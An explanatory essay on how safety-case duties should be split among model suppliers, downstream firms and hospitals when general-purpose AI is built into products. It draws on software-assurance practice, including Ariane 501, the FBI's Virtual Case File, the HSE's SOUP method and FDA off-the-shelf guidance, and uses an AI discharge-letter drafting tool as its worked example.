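# Off-the-shelf and bespoke software as a guide to safety case duties for firms that deploy general-purpose AI

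## What are packaged and bespoke software, and what is a safety case?

Organisations ordinarily get a computer program as either packaged or bespoke software. Packaged software, such as a spreadsheet program, is a standard product that a vendor sells to many buyers, who take it as it is and see little of how the vendor made it. Bespoke software, such as a crew-rostering system for a single airline, is what a developer builds to one customer's requirements, usually once. Over several decades, medicine, aviation and other safety-critical fields worked out rules for who must show what when a bought-in program is used in a dangerous machine. Firms that build products on artificial intelligence (AI) models now have a similar problem, because another company trained the model and somebody has to show that the finished product is safe. Nobody appears to have published the whole comparison, so the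 five predictions it suggests about who should prove what are new and need checking against practice.

The difference between packaged and bespoke software that matters most for safety is when the developer meets the customer. *Customer-Developer Links in Software Development* (Keil and Carmel, 1995) compares custom projects with packages. A custom project usually has one customer, whom the developers know before they start and who often works in the same building. A package has many customers, most of whom appear only after the product goes on sale, and the vendor measures success by sales and good reviews. Keil and Carmel also compared 14 pairs of projects, each pair from the same company, and in 11 pairs the more successful project had more channels to its customers. This evidence is soft because the managers chose which project counted as the success. Still, a developer who can ask the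 customer what a program is for will probably know more about what could go wrong with it.

Many systems combine packaged and bespoke software. An off-the-shelf component is generally available software that a firm builds into a larger system without controlling its development. For example, an operating system is an off-the-shelf component when it is built into a bedside heart monitor, but just a packaged product when it runs on an office computer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, says in *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023) that a manufacturer who uses such a component generally gives up control of its life cycle, meaning how its developer writes, updates and eventually stops supporting it. The manufacturer is still responsible for the safety of the device.

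### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the 1957 Windscale reactor fire (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, 2025). Offshore oil and the railways followed after disasters in the late 1980s. Before safety cases, an operator could claim safety by following the regulator's detailed rules. With a safety case, the regulator sets the goal and the operator has to argue that the system meets it.

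The argument starts from a claim and splits it into sub-claims until each is small enough for a piece of evidence to support. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, works through the control system of an industrial press. The top claim is that the control logic is free of faults. Kelly supports it by arguing that the system meets all its safety requirements and that the software contains none of the hazards the engineers have identified. A hazard is a situation that could lead to harm. One sub-claim is that the press can close unintentionally, once past the point of no return in its stroke, only if a component fails. The evidence for this is a fault tree, which works back from a feared event to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and the results of tests aimed at the hazard. The argument also assumes that the engineers have identified every hazard.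 If they missed one, the top claim can be false even if every test passes.

*The future of goal-based assurance cases*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, ranks deterministic arguments, such as a formal proof or an exhaustive test, above probabilistic ones, such as a failure rate from statistical testing. It ranks qualitative arguments last, for instance that competent staff followed a recognised standard. Evidence can also be black-box, meaning it comes from testing and field experience without sight of the internals, or white-box, meaning it comes from analysing the design, the code or the development process. A buyer of packaged software mostly has to rely on black-box evidence.

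Safety cases have drawn fair criticism. Kelly warns that a firm's document called the Safety Case may not be one, because it can contain hundreds of pages of analysis that never form an argument. The review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 identified the danger of safety cases becoming a bureaucratic paper exercise. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases, but concede that industries adopted them because they look sensible and that there is no conclusive evidence that they are useful.

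A safety case is made for a given use in a given setting because, as Kelly writes, "context-free safety is impossible to argue". Kelly invites the reader to try it with a house brick. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, use the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its designers limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before anyone comes near. The two safety cases would share rather little, even though the robot is the same.

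Bishop and colleagues hold that nobody can call a component safe in isolation, which is awkward for firms that sell parts, though a component's maker should be able to show that it behaves as its published specification describes. Car makers have a procedure for analysing a part before anyone knows which vehicle it will go into. McDermid and colleagues found this hard in practice, even for an electric motor, because the analyst has to cover every arrangement a customer might choose, such as a motor at each wheel or a single motor on the rear axle. They judge this more complex than analysing one actual car. A component safety case has to overcome the same difficulty, because it argues for one part under stated assumptions so that other firms can use it in their own safety cases.

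### Building on somebody else's model

A general-purpose AI model, also called a foundation model, is one that a company trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. Habli and colleagues stress that the developer creates such a model without explicitly considering the final system it will go into. Its uses are therefore harder to predict than those of a motor, which always turns something.

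The supplier is the firm that trains a model or makes a component and provides it to others. The downstream firm builds that model or component into its own system. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses "downstream developer" a little more narrowly, for anyone who modifies another party's foundation model, which excludes firms that use a model without modifying it.

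Downstream firms can build on a model in several ways, which differ in how much of the model the firm can access. Calling the model over a network gives the least access. The firm's software sends text to the supplier's computers, where the model stays, and gets text back.

The firm can also add instructions and documents to the text it sends. In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, a team working with records from five London hospitals combined template instructions with a patient's clinical notes and had OpenAI's GPT-4 write the summary. The team developed the system on 43 hospital stays and kept 9 for testing, which is enough to show that the approach can work but not nearly enough to find a rare error. The firm can go further and connect the model to tools that search a drug database or add an entry to a patient's record, but then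 a wrong output can lead to a wrong action.

All of this leaves the model as the supplier made it. Fine-tuning, by contrast, is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour. It usually alters the model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model produces. Some suppliers let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the supplier's machines. Others publish the weights, so a firm can download them and run its own copy, fine-tuned or not. Firms often combine these methods. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European university hospital that both ran the Chinese model Qwen3-235B on its own premises and supplied it with patient data, local clinical documents and medical literature. After a pilot with 28 physicians, 1,028 people used it over five months.

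### The discharge letter

Suppose a firm fine-tunes a supplier's model to draft discharge letters and sells the product to hospitals. A discharge letter tells the patient and the family doctor about the diagnoses, test results and treatments from a hospital stay, and what has to happen next. A doctor reads the draft, corrects it and signs it.

Similar products are already in use. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, has one live at a London hospital trust. According to EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show* (2026), other companies' foundation models write parts of the letter. Nation.Cymru's *AI cuts time spent writing clinic letters by 70%* (2026) reports that critical care clinicians spent 54% less time on discharge letters in a small Welsh trial of a tool that drafts notes from clinical conversations.

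The two errors that matter most here are omissions, which leave out something in the record that the patient's later care depends on, and hallucinations, which add clinical information that the record does not support. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, physicians giving feedback found a summary that described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as "severe" when it was "moderate" in the notes. A doctor who believed the summary might have chosen the wrong treatment. When the physicians found inaccuracies, though, they reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. Omissions are also harder to catch, because a reviewer has to notice that something is missing from the summary.

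The top claim of a very small safety case for the product might be that when doctors at one named hospital draft letters with it and then sign them, the letters are acceptably safe for adult inpatients. This claim could have four sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts seldom omit or invent facts that matter to later care | Doctors compare drafts with the records, without knowing who or what wrote them | The test records resemble this hospital's patients |
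| The signing doctor catches most of the errors that remain | A trial with planted errors | Doctors on the ward have as much time as doctors in the trial |
| Fine-tuning did not damage behaviour that the firm relies on | The same tests before and after fine-tuning | The tests cover that behaviour |
| The model in service is the model that the firm tested | Release records and a version check | No change to the model escapes those records |

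Such a case is likely to fail in the right-hand column. For the first row, Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a study of 1,294 hospital stays in which 12 doctors, who did not know which summaries were AI-generated, approved 92% of the AI summaries with only minor changes and 70% of the clinicians' own. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight blinded clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital reviewed 292 pairs of summaries, and the physicians' summaries did better. Both reviewers trusted the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the AI's in 85.3%. The studies asked different questions about different tools, so nobody can attribute the gap to the hospitals alone. But the London figure would give a firm only weak evidence that its tool was safe in a Dutch hospital.

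Doctors' organisations are worried about what the second row describes. In Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026), the chair of the Royal College of GPs asks for an independent evaluation of any such tool, including tests in high-pressure settings, before hospitals use it more widely. Another interviewee says clinicians could miss mistakes if they come to rely on the drafts and stop checking them carefully.

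No single party knows enough to fill in the whole table. The supplier knows what data and methods it used in training and what its own tests found, but not that somebody plans to use the model on cardiology notes. The firm knows the task, the letters it used for fine-tuning and the software around the model, but it may never have seen the supplier's training data. The hospital knows its patients and staff, including which abbreviations its surgeons use and how late in a shift the letters are due. Williams and colleagues write that downstream developers, such as the firm, may lack the access or information to find the risks in their own modifications, and that upstream developers, such as the supplier, are unlikely to foresee every modification.

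Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, argues that organisations at the end of the chain need details from those higher up to meet their legal duties, and need a way to report problems to whoever can fix them. England already has part of this for health software. The manufacturer must give the hospital a clinical safety case report. According to the NHS AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, this report lists the risk controls that the manufacturer has passed on to the hospital. The hospital must then assess the risks of its own setting. Handing over a document is easier than deciding which claims the supplier, the firm and the hospital should each have to prove.

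## What does the split predict about who should prove what?

A reasonable starting rule is that whoever can most easily check a claim should have to prove it. The rule gives different answers for packaged and bespoke software because buyers and sellers hold different shares of the knowledge, control and money in each market.

| Question | Packaged software | Bespoke software |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see the internals? | The vendor | The developer, and the customer if the contract allows it |
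| Who knows the use? | Each buyer | The customer, who explains it to the developer |
| Who controls changes? | The vendor | The customer, who pays for each one |
| Who pays for evidence? | All the buyers, through the price | One customer |
| How much can a buyer demand? | Little, beyond choosing another product | A lot before signing, less afterwards |

Research from the 1990s mostly supports this. Keil and Carmel list trade shows, user groups, focus groups and salespeople as channels that mainly package developers use to hear from customers. They list workshops where customers and developers work out the requirements together as a channel for custom projects. Carmel and Sawyer (1998), in *Packaged software development teams*, found that package developers were further from their users than developers of custom information systems, worked under intense time pressure and had a less mature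 development process. Vendors can now collect crash reports automatically, but these don't show what the customer was using the program for.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information Technology as an Integrating Force in Manufacturing* gives the usual argument for buying a package, which is that many organisations share the cost of developing and maintaining it. They could share the cost of safety evidence too. If an analysis of the source code cost $1 million and 100,000 customers bought the program, each would pay $10. But most of them use it in offices and would rather not pay the $10, so the vendor has little reason to commission the analysis unless dangerous industries make up a good part of its sales. Buyers do produce one kind of evidence for free, by using the program and reporting its failures.

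Buyers of off-the-shelf software have less say over what the vendor does next. The technical publisher InformIT describes how competition pushes vendors to keep adding and changing features when buyers building larger systems would prefer the features to stay the same. Buyers then tend to accept new releases even when the changes disrupt their own work.

A bespoke customer can ask for more, but should do so before signing the contract. Britain's Ministry of Defence bought eight Chinook Mk3 helicopters under a contract that, according to the UK Parliament's *Report on MoD's Chinook helicopter programme* (2009), prevented easy access to the source code that was key to certifying them as airworthy. In 4NI's *RAF helicopter delays could have put lives at risk*, the chairman of the parliamentary committee says the ministry therefore could not show that the helicopters were safe to fly. That was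 enough to keep them out of service, whether or not the software had a dangerous fault. The National Audit Office's *Ministry of Defence Chinook Mk3 helicopters* records that in 2007, after years of slow progress, the ministry started converting them to a less capable version that could enter service sooner.

### Five predictions

Five predictions about settled practice follow from these differences. If the reasoning is right, regulators and experienced buyers in safety-critical fields should already divide the work this way. A field that had long divided the duties differently, with no worse results, would refute the predictions, but an accident at a firm that ignored its duties would not.

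The first prediction is that the firm that assembles the finished system owns its safety case. Hazards depend on how the system is used, and the assembler is usually the first firm in the supply chain to know that. The assembler also sees how the parts combine. Basili and Boehm point out in *COTS-Based Systems Top 10 List* (COTS means commercial off-the-shelf) that *n* products have up to *n*(*n* − 1)/2 interfaces between them. Ten products can have 45 interfaces, and the maker of any one product deals with at most nine of them. For a product that drafts discharge letters, the firm that sells it would own the safety case, and the hospital would be answerable for how its wards use it. The prediction would be wrong if regulators regularly accepted a component maker's certificate in place of an argument about the whole system.

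The second prediction is that a mass-market supplier owes no safety case for any particular use, because it cannot argue for the safety of uses it doesn't know about. Buyers instead rely on a record of wide use and known faults rather than inspecting the software. In *Justifying the use of software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP) in safety related applications*, Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome give theoretical and practical reasons to expect a program to become more reliable with extensive use, as users report faults and the developer corrects them. They expect this to work best for small, stable programs with good fault reporting.

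Thomas (2017), in *Safety-Critical Systems*, trusts this kind of evidence much less. The evidence holds only if future inputs resemble past ones, somebody detected and recorded every dangerous failure, and nobody changed the software in the meantime. Thomas writes that most arguments for reusing software in safety-critical systems fail all three conditions, and that customers and regulators accept them far too often. Prediction 2 would fail if buyers in dangerous industries insisted on inspection even for minor uses, or if the law made vendors argue that their software is safe for each buyer's purpose.

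The third prediction is that, for a critical use, the buyer must get more evidence or design the system so that the component's failure does no harm. Thomas's lecture includes arithmetic that shows why. To be 99% confident that a program fails no more than once in 10,000 hours, an engineer needs about 46,000 hours without a failure. The target for catastrophic failures in aircraft is one in a billion hours, which would take 4.6 billion failure-free hours, or around 500,000 years. A million copies of a popular program running day and night would accumulate those hours in about six months. But the hours count only if the copies met the inputs they would meet in an aircraft and somebody recorded every dangerous failure, and office use doesn't normally meet those conditions.

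The buyer then has to look inside the component, test it much harder or make its failures tolerable. Bishop and colleagues suggest software "wrappers" that restrict which of the component's features the system can use and check its results, along with separate interlocks that limit the damage. They also warn that the extra analysis can be expensive compared with a component engineered to the relevant safety standard from the start. In the discharge-letter product, the main defence is the signing doctor, who is a poor defence when rushed. If a regulator let a package control something lethal because the package was popular, with nothing to catch its failures, that would be evidence against the prediction.

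The fourth prediction is that whoever alters a component takes over the duties for it. The vendor's tests and other buyers' fault reports cover the program as the vendor released it. Once a firm has altered its copy, only that firm knows what is different. On this view, a firm that fine-tunes a model on discharge letters cannot use the supplier's test results as evidence about its own version. It is less clear how much duty should pass, since a firm that redesigns one screen surely does not become responsible for all the calculations underneath. Rules that left the original maker fully responsible for another firm's alterations would contradict even a modest version of the prediction.

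Prediction 5 is that evidence about software applies only to the version it came from. Thomas advises treating all earlier evidence from tests and operation as irrelevant after any change, unless somebody can prove that the change cannot affect how often the software fails. This is harder on buyers of packages than on bespoke customers, because the vendor decides when to release a new version, and that version has little record of use when it arrives. A safety-critical industry that carried evidence over from release to release without analysing the changes, and had no more accidents as a result, would count against the prediction.

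### Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's attitude and movement. The project had reused the unit's design, and particularly its software, almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where this failure had never happened.

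One function in the software aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that controllers could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it, but the project kept it for commonality, presumably because engineers thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

The function converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a format with a maximum value. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause an error in such a conversion and had protected four. They left the other three, including this one, unprotected because they wanted to keep the computer's workload under 80% and believed the values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. They were right about Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as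 fast. The number exceeded the maximum, and the unit's computer shut itself down, as its specification required. The back-up unit ran the same software and had failed in the same way a twentieth of a second earlier. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

This case supports Prediction 1 fairly well. The unit's supplier had followed the specification, but the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of it. The project did simulate complete flights, but with a software stand-in for the unit. The Board saw a definite risk in assuming that the unit's separate qualification, or its earlier use on Ariane 4, had validated it. Investigators later reproduced the failure by running simulations with the unit's software and the actual trajectory.

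The Board saw a role for the supplier too. It noted that the supplier could have exposed the fault with a ground test, using simulated signals for the predicted flight. It also wanted every mission-critical device to come with a declaration of its limitations, which might have alerted somebody to the mismatch. An assembler can hardly take responsibility for the safety case without knowing the limits of its components.

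The two identical units are a reason for caution about prediction 3. The project had designed for random hardware failures, and a spare protects well against those. But a spare running the same software is useless against a design fault in that software, because both copies meet the same conditions and fail together.

Prediction 5 needs an amendment, because evidence applies to a version of the software in a particular setting. The software had hardly changed between Ariane 4 and Ariane 5, but the evidence from Ariane 4 lost its value because the rocket was different. A buyer who freezes the version therefore still needs new evidence when the setting changes. The accident also suggests that requiring new evidence for every change has a drawback, since it gives engineers a reason to leave a useless function running.

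Ariane 501 does not test predictions 2 or 4. The unit was a specialist component that its supplier delivered to the project's specification, so nobody relied on a mass market to find its faults. The failure also did not come from a buyer's alteration.

### The Virtual Case File

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had the opposite kind of failure, with a system that a contractor wrote for it alone. In June 2001 it hired Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) to put a web interface on its old investigative programs. After the attacks of 11 September, the FBI instead asked for the Virtual Case File, a new case management system.

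Goldstein's (2005) magazine investigation of the project describes six months of workshops in which agents and SAIC's engineers drew up more than 800 pages of requirements, some about where a button should go on a page. To save time, SAIC divided the programming among eight teams, but then found the teams' work too difficult to combine. SAIC counted about 400 change requests between December 2002 and December 2003.

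SAIC delivered the first version that December, and the FBI rejected it. SAIC replied that some of the supposed deficiencies were new requests. According to the House Appropriations Committee's *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Implementation of Virtual Case File* (2005), the agency managing the contract arbitrated and classed 20 of 65 issues as changes to the requirements and the rest as faults to fix. Goldstein gives the figures as 19 of 59, also about a third. The contract contained no acceptance criteria that could have settled the dispute. One official described the FBI's attitude as "I'll know it when I see it". Outside reviewers advised the FBI to start again with off-the-shelf software, and it dropped the project in March 2005, at a cost of $170 million.

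The FBI had much of what a bespoke customer is supposed to have. Its agents met the engineers constantly, and some worked at SAIC's data centre. Managers in Keil and Carmel's study rated workshops of this kind five out of five, though only four successful custom projects had used them. Being close to the developer evidently does not help much if the customer cannot turn its needs into testable requirements.

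The FBI also became the assembler without being equipped for it. It had planned to use one contractor for the software, computers and networks, but the Justice Department made it use more than one to reduce risk, so the FBI had to fit two contractors' work together. It was short of systems engineers, and the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization* (2005) found that it did not hire a professional integrator until the end of 2003. The duty that Prediction 1 assigns to the assembler achieves little if the assembler lacks the skill to carry it out.

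The case's lesson about bargaining power is less clear. FBI managers told the Inspector General that they had been "largely at the mercy of the contractors", because the contract reimbursed costs for a best effort and set no penalty for missing a milestone. Contractors advising the FBI blamed weak management more than the contract's terms. Most of the officials and developers whom House investigators asked thought this type of contract was best for software with uncertain requirements, if the customer managed it firmly.

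This evidence concerns the work of assembling a system and relates only indirectly to safety. The Virtual Case File never went into full service and had no safety case, so it cannot confirm that the assembler should own one, and it has no bearing on predictions 2 to 5. It also does not show that the FBI should have bought a package from the start. In *Sentinel, or the case of the high price of technical delivery risk*, Lerner describes costly failures in the successor project too, despite at least 18 oversight and governance bodies being involved.

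### When suppliers provide too little evidence

The evidence from British defence projects is closer to the question, because there the assembler, which defence engineers call the integrator, did have to produce a safety case. In *A Framework for Determining the Sufficiency of Software Safety Assurance*, Hawkins and Kelly of the University of York draw on experience with large military systems that combine bespoke and previously developed software from many suppliers. They report that integrators often had to do a lot of expensive work, on top of what the suppliers had done, to make the overall safety case.

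They blame this partly on suppliers who gave too little evidence, or who claimed their software was safe without demonstrating it. Suppliers also differed over what counted as an acceptable approach to software safety, and did not understand how their software could contribute to a hazard in the finished aircraft or ship. Hawkins and Kelly offer informed testimony but do not count projects or add up costs, so how common the problem was remains unclear.

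Suppliers cannot work out alone how dangerous their software's failures are. The maker of a cockpit display may know that it occasionally freezes for two seconds, but needs the integrator to explain whether a pilot might be relying on it to land at the time. Hawkins and Kelly therefore want integrators to specify, early in the project, which software failures would contribute to which hazards, and how critical each contribution is. *An Overview of the SoBP for Software in the Context of DS*, guidance by Menon, Hawkins and colleagues on a British defence safety standard, warns that information can be lost in both directions where a contract divides two organisations.

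In return, the supplier has to show, by whatever method it likes, that its software meets the safety requirements. More critical software needs stronger proof. For software of low criticality, some doubt may remain as long as nobody expects it to lead to a breach of those requirements in normal operation. For the most critical software, Hawkins and Kelly ask for certainty that it will always meet them, which looks more like an ideal than something a supplier could achieve. If the software already exists, the integrator cannot change how it was developed, but the evidence still has to meet the same criteria, and any gaps must be filled before the software goes into the aircraft.

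The York work supports predictions 1 and 3, since the integrator ended up doing the work when evidence was missing, and critical uses called for more of it. It fits prediction 2 less well. Hawkins and Kelly treat thin evidence as a defect to be fixed, and they want the supplier to remain responsible, as far as practicable, for demonstrating that its software is safe. A defence ministry can write that into a contract because it is a large customer and many of its suppliers build to order. So mass-market suppliers are probably free of such duties as much because each buyer has little bargaining power as because the suppliers don't know what their buyers are doing. If so, buyers acting together, or a regulator acting for them, could get evidence that no buyer could get alone.

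Menon and colleagues allow integrators to leave a gap in the evidence when the cost of filling it would be out of proportion to the benefit. The firm that sells the discharge-letter product would have to make the same judgement about its supplier's model, as one of that supplier's thousands of customers.

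## How does a buyer justify software it cannot inspect?

A customer with so little bargaining power has to build most of the safety argument itself. Medical and nuclear regulators have accepted such arguments for decades and leave nearly all the work to the firm that puts the component into its system.

### A method for software of uncertain pedigree

In about 2001, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), commissioned a general method for justifying such software. *Justifying the use of software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP)*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome, summarises the method, which is meant for software ranging from a graphics library to an operating system or a complete industrial controller. According to Adelard, the consultancy that did the research, the HSE offered the method as an illustration of a principled approach, not necessarily as its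 own policy.

The method builds the safety case in five stages. Engineers first write down what the system must do to be safe, without assuming any particular technology. They then choose an architecture, which defines the system's parts and what each one does. In the third stage they show that the finished system follows that design and that the planned tests gave the expected results. At installation they check the set-up and arrange for users to report faults. They also look for workarounds, because a buyer often cannot fix a fault in somebody else's component. In the last stage, which continues for the life of the system, engineers assess whether it is safe in practice.

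Bought-in software matters most in the second stage. The engineers ask, for each candidate architecture, how every component could fail dangerously and what would limit the harm. They then compare the options on cost, including the cost of getting the evidence and keeping it up to date. Sometimes they conclude that the bought-in software is too difficult to justify and leave it out.

Bishop and colleagues list several defences that don't require the buyer to see inside the component:

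- Partitioning keeps the component apart from the safety functions, for example on a separate computer, so that its failures cannot spread to them.
- A wrapper, the buyer's own layer of code around the component, restricts its features and checks its results.
- Diversity means using different products for the same job, in the hope that they will not fail together. The two identical units on Ariane 501 lacked it.
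- An external interlock is a separate safeguard, such as a relief valve that opens at a set pressure whatever the software does.

A wrapper can stop only the wrong answers it can detect. In the discharge-letter product, a wrapper could compare every drug and dose in the draft with the hospital's prescribing record and hold back any letter that didn't match. A sentence about why the surgeon changed the plan would be much harder to check, because there is no list to compare it with. Partitioning is easier here, since the firm can give the model no means of changing the patient's record.

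Partitioning inside a bought-in product is harder to prove. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2003), in *Software criticality analysis of COTS/SOUP*, ranked the parts of a commercial product by their importance to safety and tried to show that the less important parts could not interfere with the others. They analysed both the design documents and the code, and found that analysing the documents alone would have been misleading. A buyer who has only the vendor's architecture diagram should therefore be careful about relying on the separations it shows.

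Along with the defences, the buyer compiles an evidence profile for each component. The profile summarises the available test results, analyses, field experience and outside certificates, together with the program's size, stability and hours of use, from which the buyer can estimate a worst-case failure rate. Black-box evidence is often enough, but for the most critical functions, analysing the source code may be essential. A firm that standardises on a few components can reuse their profiles in later systems. It can also try each new release in a low-risk system first, to gather some evidence before anyone's safety depends on it.

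The method fits prediction 3, that a critical use requires more evidence or a design in which the component's failure does no harm. This is weak confirmation because the prediction drew on the same paper. The worked example is more informative, since it shows how little a small team could know about a component and still justify using it.

### DUST-EXPERT

DUST-EXPERT is a program that advises industry on safety measures for handling explosive dusts. Its worst possible failure is to give dangerous advice that looks correct. Its developers could ignore speed and availability, because a user who gets no answer is not misled. They had to justify the program to safety integrity level 2, the second lowest of four levels in the international standard for safety-related electronics. That level allowed between 1 and 10 dangerous results per 1,000 consultations.

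The developers relied on several products they had not written, either inside the program or as tools for building and testing it. For most of these, the main evidence was a large number of users and the vendor's track record. Fault histories were available for two, the Prolog and C++ systems.

| Product and its job | Dangerous failure | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Windows, the operating system | It fails to display something or to read a file | The user notices a crash or a freeze |
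| LPA Prolog, which runs the expert rules | It produces faulty code | Separate analysis of the code, acceptance tests and statistical tests |
| Microsoft Visual C++, for the user interface | It produces faulty code | The same checks |
| Microsoft Visual Test, which automates tests | It misses failures | Manual tests on an older Windows version, and tests by the HSE |
| IFAD toolbox, which works out the correct answers for tests | It gives a wrong answer as the correct one | The program is unlikely to contain a matching fault |

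In one line of the table, the developers argued that the user would know when Windows failed. Nobody inspected its millions of lines of code or claimed that it was reliable. The argument seems right for crashes, but an operating system could also corrupt a number without crashing. The program helped guard against this by repeating the user's inputs back, which would reveal corrupted data, and the statistical tests helped by covering the user interface as well as the calculations.

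The target for those statistical tests was the stricter end of the range, one dangerous result in 1,000 consultations. Being 99% confident of that rate takes about 4,600 consecutive test consultations without a dangerous result, by the arithmetic in Thomas's lecture. The test cases also have to resemble real consultations. A run of this length was practical for DUST-EXPERT because its developers had written a mathematical specification of the right answers, so a computer could mark the tests.

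Neither part of this argument carries over easily to the discharge-letter product. A language model doesn't freeze when it invents a diagnosis, and the false sentence reads as smoothly as a true one. A computer also has no specification from which to work out the correct letter, so doctors would have to mark the tests. At 15 minutes each, 4,600 letters would take 1,150 hours of doctors' time. A large firm could pay for that once, but probably not for every small change to its product.

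### The FDA's guidance on off-the-shelf software

The FDA expects much the same from the makers of medical devices. Under its 2023 guidance, a manufacturer's application to sell a device should answer six questions about each off-the-shelf component: what it is, which hardware and software it needs, how the manufacturer will make sure users set it up properly, what it does in the device, how the manufacturer knows it works, and how the manufacturer will keep track of it. The guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer may use another approach that meets the law.

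The FDA wants specific answers that give the component's version, release date and patch number, the reasons it suits this device, and its expected design limitations. The manufacturer should name the exact version in its test plans and test that version as part of the device. If users may run the device with several versions of the component, the manufacturer should validate the device with each one. The application also includes a current list of the component's known defects. This supports prediction 5, that evidence about software applies only to the version it came from.

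Ideally, the device should check its software every time it starts. If any title, version or configuration is wrong, it should warn the operator and shut down to a safe state. A firm that runs its own copy of a language model could make this check by computing a checksum, a short number that changes if the file of weights changes. A firm that calls the model over a network can only read the version label that the supplier's computers send back, and has to trust it.

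The manufacturer must submit enhanced documentation if a failure or flaw in the device's software could create a hazardous situation with a probable risk of death or serious injury, and basic documentation otherwise. In one FDA example, a device that runs on a phone's operating system and tracks eye movements to help assess mild concussion needs only basic documentation. In another, a program that screens images for retinal disease needs enhanced documentation because a false result could seriously harm the patient. The enhanced level also applies to the ordinary operating system the program runs on.

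Manufacturers have to choose the level before taking any risk controls into account. If the discharge-letter product were a medical device, the firm could not justify the basic level by pointing out that a doctor reads every draft. A letter that left out a blood thinner could contribute to a stroke, so the enhanced level would probably apply.

Both levels require a description of the component, a risk assessment and test results. The enhanced level adds Section III.D of the guidance, which concerns the component's developer. The manufacturer should assure the FDA that the developer's methods were appropriate and sufficient for this use, for example by reviewing how the developer designed, built and tested the software. The manufacturer should also show how the component will keep working if the developer changes it or stops support. If the manufacturer cannot get assurance about the developer's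 methods, and the risk remaining after all controls is unacceptable, the component may be unsuitable for the device.

The FDA suggests giving up the component only if both of those conditions hold. A manufacturer who never sees the developer's records can still use the software if other defences make the remaining risk acceptable. This closely matches prediction 3, and supports it better than the HSE's method does because the prediction did not come from the FDA's guidance.

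In an appendix on maintenance, which covers new versions, the FDA accepts that black-box testing can support some claims about a new component. But because the component brings unknown logic into the device, the manufacturer should also repeat the whole-system tests to check that everything else still works. The manufacturer should read the developer's release notes and lists of known errors, and search the literature and the internet for other users' experience. It also needs a plan for the component's retirement, since software on sale today "may not exist two years from now".

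According to the appendix, developers design operating systems for offices and homes, where people tolerate errors, and include many functions that a medical device will never use but that can still go wrong. The FDA does not recommend against any of these systems by name, but notes that simpler ones exist for critical work.

The FDA's approach clearly supports prediction 1, because the manufacturer remains responsible for the whole device. Prediction 2, that buyers of mass-market software rely on a record of wide use and known faults, needs correcting. The FDA does want to see the known faults, but wide use counts for almost nothing in its guidance, which mentions other users' experience mainly as something to search for when a component changes. The main evidence is the manufacturer's own testing of the exact version, even for low-risk devices. The rest of the prediction holds at the basic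 level, where the FDA does not normally want to see anything about the developer's methods.

The FDA's 2023 guidance on off-the-shelf software is somewhat less burdensome than the previous version. *FDA updates off-the-shelf software guidance to reflect least burdensome approach*, from the regulatory affairs society RAPS, reports that the FDA dropped a decision tree for rating the software's risk and now relies on the manufacturer's general risk management file. The duty to control purchases is in binding regulations. NSF's *FDA Updates Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026) reports that a new quality regulation, which incorporates the international standard ISO 13485, has replaced the one the guidance cites.

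### Medical software standards and nuclear plants

Device makers in many countries also follow IEC 62304, an international standard for developing and maintaining medical software, published in 2006 and amended in 2015. In that standard, SOUP stands for "software of unknown provenance" and covers generally available software not developed for use in a medical device, as well as older software without adequate records of its development.

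The standard sorts software into three safety classes, from A, where a failure cannot lead to an unacceptable risk of injury, to C, where it could lead to death or serious injury. In every class the manufacturer must record the title, maker and version of each SOUP item and plan for upgrades, bug fixes, patches and obsolescence. In classes B and C it must specify what it needs the item to do and which hardware and software the item needs to run properly. Where the item's failure could contribute to a hazard, the manufacturer must also check any list of known faults the supplier has published. In class C it must work out which parts of the software to keep separate to control the risks, and how to make that separation effective.

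All of these duties fall on the manufacturer, and none on the supplier of the SOUP item, so IEC 62304 fits prediction 2 better than the FDA's enhanced level does. But the check on known faults is useful only if the supplier publishes them. Operating system vendors usually do, with version numbers. Language model suppliers publish test scores and general descriptions of weaknesses, which are much less useful to an engineer who wants to know whether version 4.2 of a model drops negations from cardiology notes.

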